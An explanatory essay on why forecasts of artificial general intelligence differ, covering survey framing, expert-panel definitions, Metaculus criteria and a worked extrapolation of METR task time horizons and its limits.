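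The order of the questions may also have mattered. The researchers who forecast the automation of every occupation had just answered questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

Some researchers may also have misread the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the think tank RAND, says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace's wording requires only that the machines could be built, not that anyone uses them. If this misreading can appear in a specialist review of AGI forecasts, busy researchers probably made it too.

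Even with a single definition, the forecast date can depend on how the question is asked. Grace asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a given year. In 2016, for one image-recognition task, the first method gave a 50% chance by 2020 and the second gave a 50% chance by 2026. The RAND review estimates that such differences in framing can shift a date by 10 to 15 years.

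The 69-year gap is therefore a poor measure of how far apart the two targets are. It mainly shows that the researchers did not hold their dates firmly, which is a reason to distrust 2047 as well as 2116.

### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others who answer regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round held in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

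1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This definition settles several choices that most definitions leave open, including who the AI is compared with, the share of tasks, the cost and the year of the human standard. But a footnote on the same page summarises it as outperforming "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

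The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, also said 80% and gave a median of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the 50% by 80% to account for this gives a rough overall forecast of 40% by 2050.

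| By | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

### What a question about agreement measures

Asking whether a panel will agree is a sensible way to get a clear answer, because anyone can count votes, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinion. If a system meets the definition in 2035 and it takes three years of testing to convince most of the panel, the right answer to the institute's question is 2038. If the panellists are easily impressed, the right answer could be a date before any system meets the definition.

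An earlier tournament used one person's opinion to decide whether AGI existed. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and a 20.5% chance by 2050. A panel is less likely than one philosopher to have an eccentric view, but a question decided by a panel still depends on opinion.

Questions about opinion are also easy to misreport. In LEAP's first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one in 2030. Someone certain that 30% would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if they thought rapid progress was almost impossible. The institute first reported these answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. A comment on the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, raised this as a possible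 error. According to the comment, the institute had promised to correct a different fault in its report, which didn't say the figures were about which scenario would best match reality. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also describes a problem that makes the answers hard to interpret. The newer AGI question is clearer because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

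### Public forecasting questions

The two most popular AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, instead list specific tasks that a single system has to do. Alexander summarises their resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether a forecast has come true.

| | Weaker AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Pass the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Answer expert-level questions on any subject |
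| Other mental skills | Interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games | Pass programming interviews |
| Physical skill | None | Assemble a construction kit |
| Both | Pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges | Pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges |

The biggest difference is that the stronger test requires assembling a construction kit. A language model could answer every question a professor can think of and still fail that test because it has no robot to assemble the kit. The weaker test doesn't require a robot, and today's leading models can already do most of what it lists.

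According to the RAND review, the Metaculus median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Forecasting sites need criteria that can be checked, and a short list of specific feats is usually easier to achieve than everything a person can do, so their dates tend to be earlier.

A list can also make the date too late, because AI has to complete every item on it. In 2016 the experts Grace surveyed expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. It still hadn't when Alexander wrote about the survey in 2023, though by then AI could write a decent history essay. If Metaculus had put Angry Birds on its list, forecasters would have been predicting when somebody would make the effort to solve that game.

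### Disagreement about words and disagreement about facts

The RAND review separates three events that a forecast of AGI might refer to: a company has a capable system, customers start using such systems widely, and the economy changes measurably as a result. An engineer who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a technology can take decades to affect the economy. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity.

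At one point, even the review mistakenly describes Grace's survey using a definition from a different survey, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace's survey asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than anyone, which is far harder, so a reader could wrongly conclude that experts didn't expect the easier achievement until 2047.

Giving both sides of a dispute the same definition helps show whether they disagree only about words. Often their forecasts still differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, so there was little room for confusion about the target. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter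 of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, gives a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The LEAP experts gave roughly a 20% chance by 2039 to a system that only has to beat the 90th percentile at 90% of tasks. The harder target has the much earlier date, so difficulty can't explain the difference. LEAP also requires a moderate price, a commercial product and a majority vote, and its experts answered six months earlier, but these differences would probably account for a few years at most.

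The two groups disagree about how AI works and how fast it is improving. According to the RAND review, the main disputes are whether today's methods are enough, how quickly AI will speed up AI research, and how quickly the economy will adopt the results. Forecasters can even agree about future test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expected it to take several decades. They differed largely because Erdil considered benchmarks a poorer guide to human-level AI than Lifland did.

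Definitions therefore explain some of the spread in published dates, but agreeing on one would leave a lot of it in place.

### A worked example with time horizons

To measure how much the choice of threshold changes a forecast date, a forecaster needs a scale with a known rate of progress. The best-known one for AI is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may finish much faster.

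Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time to any threshold is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. If general AI begins when a model can do a working week of 40 hours, it is 0.57 doublings away, or about 2 months. Requiring a working year of 2,000 hours instead puts it 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. The second threshold is fifty times as high as the first, but the forecast date is only about 20 months later.

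The gap between the forecast dates depends on how fast horizons grow. If they doubled every 7 months, as they did on average between 2019 and 2025, the gap would be about 40 months. If they instead grew by 27 hours every 3.6 months, it would be about 22 years.

Press coverage of the METR report included a small dispute of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says models can already do about a working week, which would be closer to 40 hours than 27. On the current trend, that difference amounts to two months of progress.

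### Requiring 80% success

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. The usual alternative to the 50% time horizon is the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. When METR published GPT-5's horizons, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that they were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

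If the ratio is still about five, today's 27 hours becomes 5.4 hours. Returning to 27 hours takes 2.3 doublings, so every forecast date becomes about 8 months later at the current speed, or 16 months later at the slower one.

| Success rate | Doubling time | Months to 40 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 months | 2 | 22 |
| 50% | 7 months | 4 | 43 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | 10 | 31 |
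| 80% | 7 months | 20 | 60 |

The dates in the table run from early 2027 to late 2031. That range is wide for someone planning a business, but much narrower than the gap between "three years" and "never".

The 80% figures are less reliable than they look. METR fits a curve to each model's results using only two adjustable numbers, which set where success falls to 50% and how steeply it falls. The 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% one, as METR (2026) explains. A model that gets better at very hard tasks could even appear to have a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve would fall more gently. A horizon at 99% success, a normal requirement for a payroll clerk, would depend even more on the assumed shape of the curve.

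### How far to trust the extrapolation

A 2,000-hour horizon is far beyond any that METR has measured. Even at shorter lengths, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used estimated rather than measured human times for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how that result changed her forecast. In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to her January prediction. If the February horizon of 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 70 hours by mid-November. The November figure may be lower partly because METR had switched to a new and harder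 set of tasks, which shows how much the measured horizon depends on the tasks.

Errors in measuring time horizons have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible error in the times humans take to complete the tasks could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by a little over 4 months.

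An error in the doubling time is more serious because its effect on the forecast date grows the further away that date is. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. According to the paper, companies have been getting quick gains by using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep growing for long.

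Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

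The biggest limitation is that the tasks are largely software tasks with answers a computer can check. METR notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI abilities differ greatly between types of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

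If real work lagged behind the tests by a constant factor of 33, it would be about 18 months behind at the current speed. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and nobody could use METR's doubling time to predict when AI will do a year of ordinary office work.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

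When people set the threshold for general AI at different points on the same scale, fast progress brings their forecast dates closer together. They may disagree, for example, about whether the threshold should be 40 hours or 2,000, 50% success or 80%, or the median worker or the best one. Irving's comparison with a drive to the Bay Area fits these disagreements well, because the car crosses the disputed stretch quickly.

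But some disagreements are about which scale to use. If one definition of AGI includes physical work and another doesn't, no number of doublings on software tasks will reconcile them. Suppose that machines will be able to do a year of desk work in late 2028, and that robots need three more doublings in skill to work as competent cooks, with each doubling taking three years. Someone who requires only desk work will say 2028, and someone who also requires cooking will say 2035. The robot figures are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. Adding cooking moved the date by seven years, compared with 20 months for raising the desk-work threshold from a week to a year.

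Lasting learning is harder to classify. A system that can reliably do 2,000-hour tasks must have some way of keeping what it learns, but if it does this by taking notes, people who don't count notes as memory will see no progress.

Judgement may be another separate kind of ability. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies have improved models at coding and mathematics by training them on problems with checkable answers, which is much harder to do for choosing a research topic. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be only temporary.

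Progress on one scale could also speed up progress on another. If AI systems take over AI research, they might solve robotics sooner than past trends suggest. That would bring the forecast dates for desk work and cooking closer together, but a forecaster would have to argue for this speed-up separately, since the time horizon doesn't measure it.

### Forecasting particular abilities

Many forecasters would rather drop the word AGI and predict something more specific. For example, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are easy to judge, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases, or turning a written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Several are still vague, such as those that require works of Pulitzer or Oscar quality, because two honest judges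 could easily disagree about whether a work meets that standard.

Specific predictions are much more useful because people can find out they were wrong. Grace's surveys also covered 32 milestones, and Alexander had judges check which ones had happened. By 2023 AI had reached nine of them sooner than the 2022 experts had expected, and the experts had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had already happened when the experts made their predictions. The median expert in 2022 didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2037, and AI has done so about a decade early. Forecasters can adjust when they learn of errors like these, but nobody has ever been able to score a forecast of AGI.

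Automated AI research is probably the most important specific target, since it could speed up everything else. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" in the same way, with software engineers in place of researchers.

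These definitions are vivid and don't rely on a list of tasks. But no company will ever face the choice they describe, so somebody would have to guess what a company would prefer. Most of the evidence is also private. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research, but outsiders may not be able to tell when a model can.

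### When the test comes before the consequence

Reaching a clear target can still disappoint people who cared about it mainly as a sign of something else. For example, in 2025 the LEAP experts gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and an OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. Many people would have expected a machine that could do this to be able to do most office jobs too.

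Epoch AI tested that expectation in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Chess programs were an earlier, smaller-scale example of the same thing.

The problem gets worse once companies know about a test, because they can train for it. The RAND review cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. A list of ten tasks is especially vulnerable, since a company could work on those ten and neglect everything else.

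Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting AI's effects directly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how much AI will have mattered by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. They gave only about a 20% chance that a majority will agree that AGI exists by 2039. Most of them apparently expect AI to change the world a great deal before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, so a government that waited for AGI before preparing would probably be late.

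Effects also have drawbacks as a measure, because they arrive after the ability that causes them, and a recession or a new law can hide them or produce similar ones. It may be best to forecast the ability and the effect separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most accounting work by 2029, and a 50% chance that, if it can, firms will employ far fewer accountants within three years. The chance of both is 30%. If AI can do the work by 2029 but accountants keep their jobs over the next three years, the forecaster will know to reconsider the second estimate.
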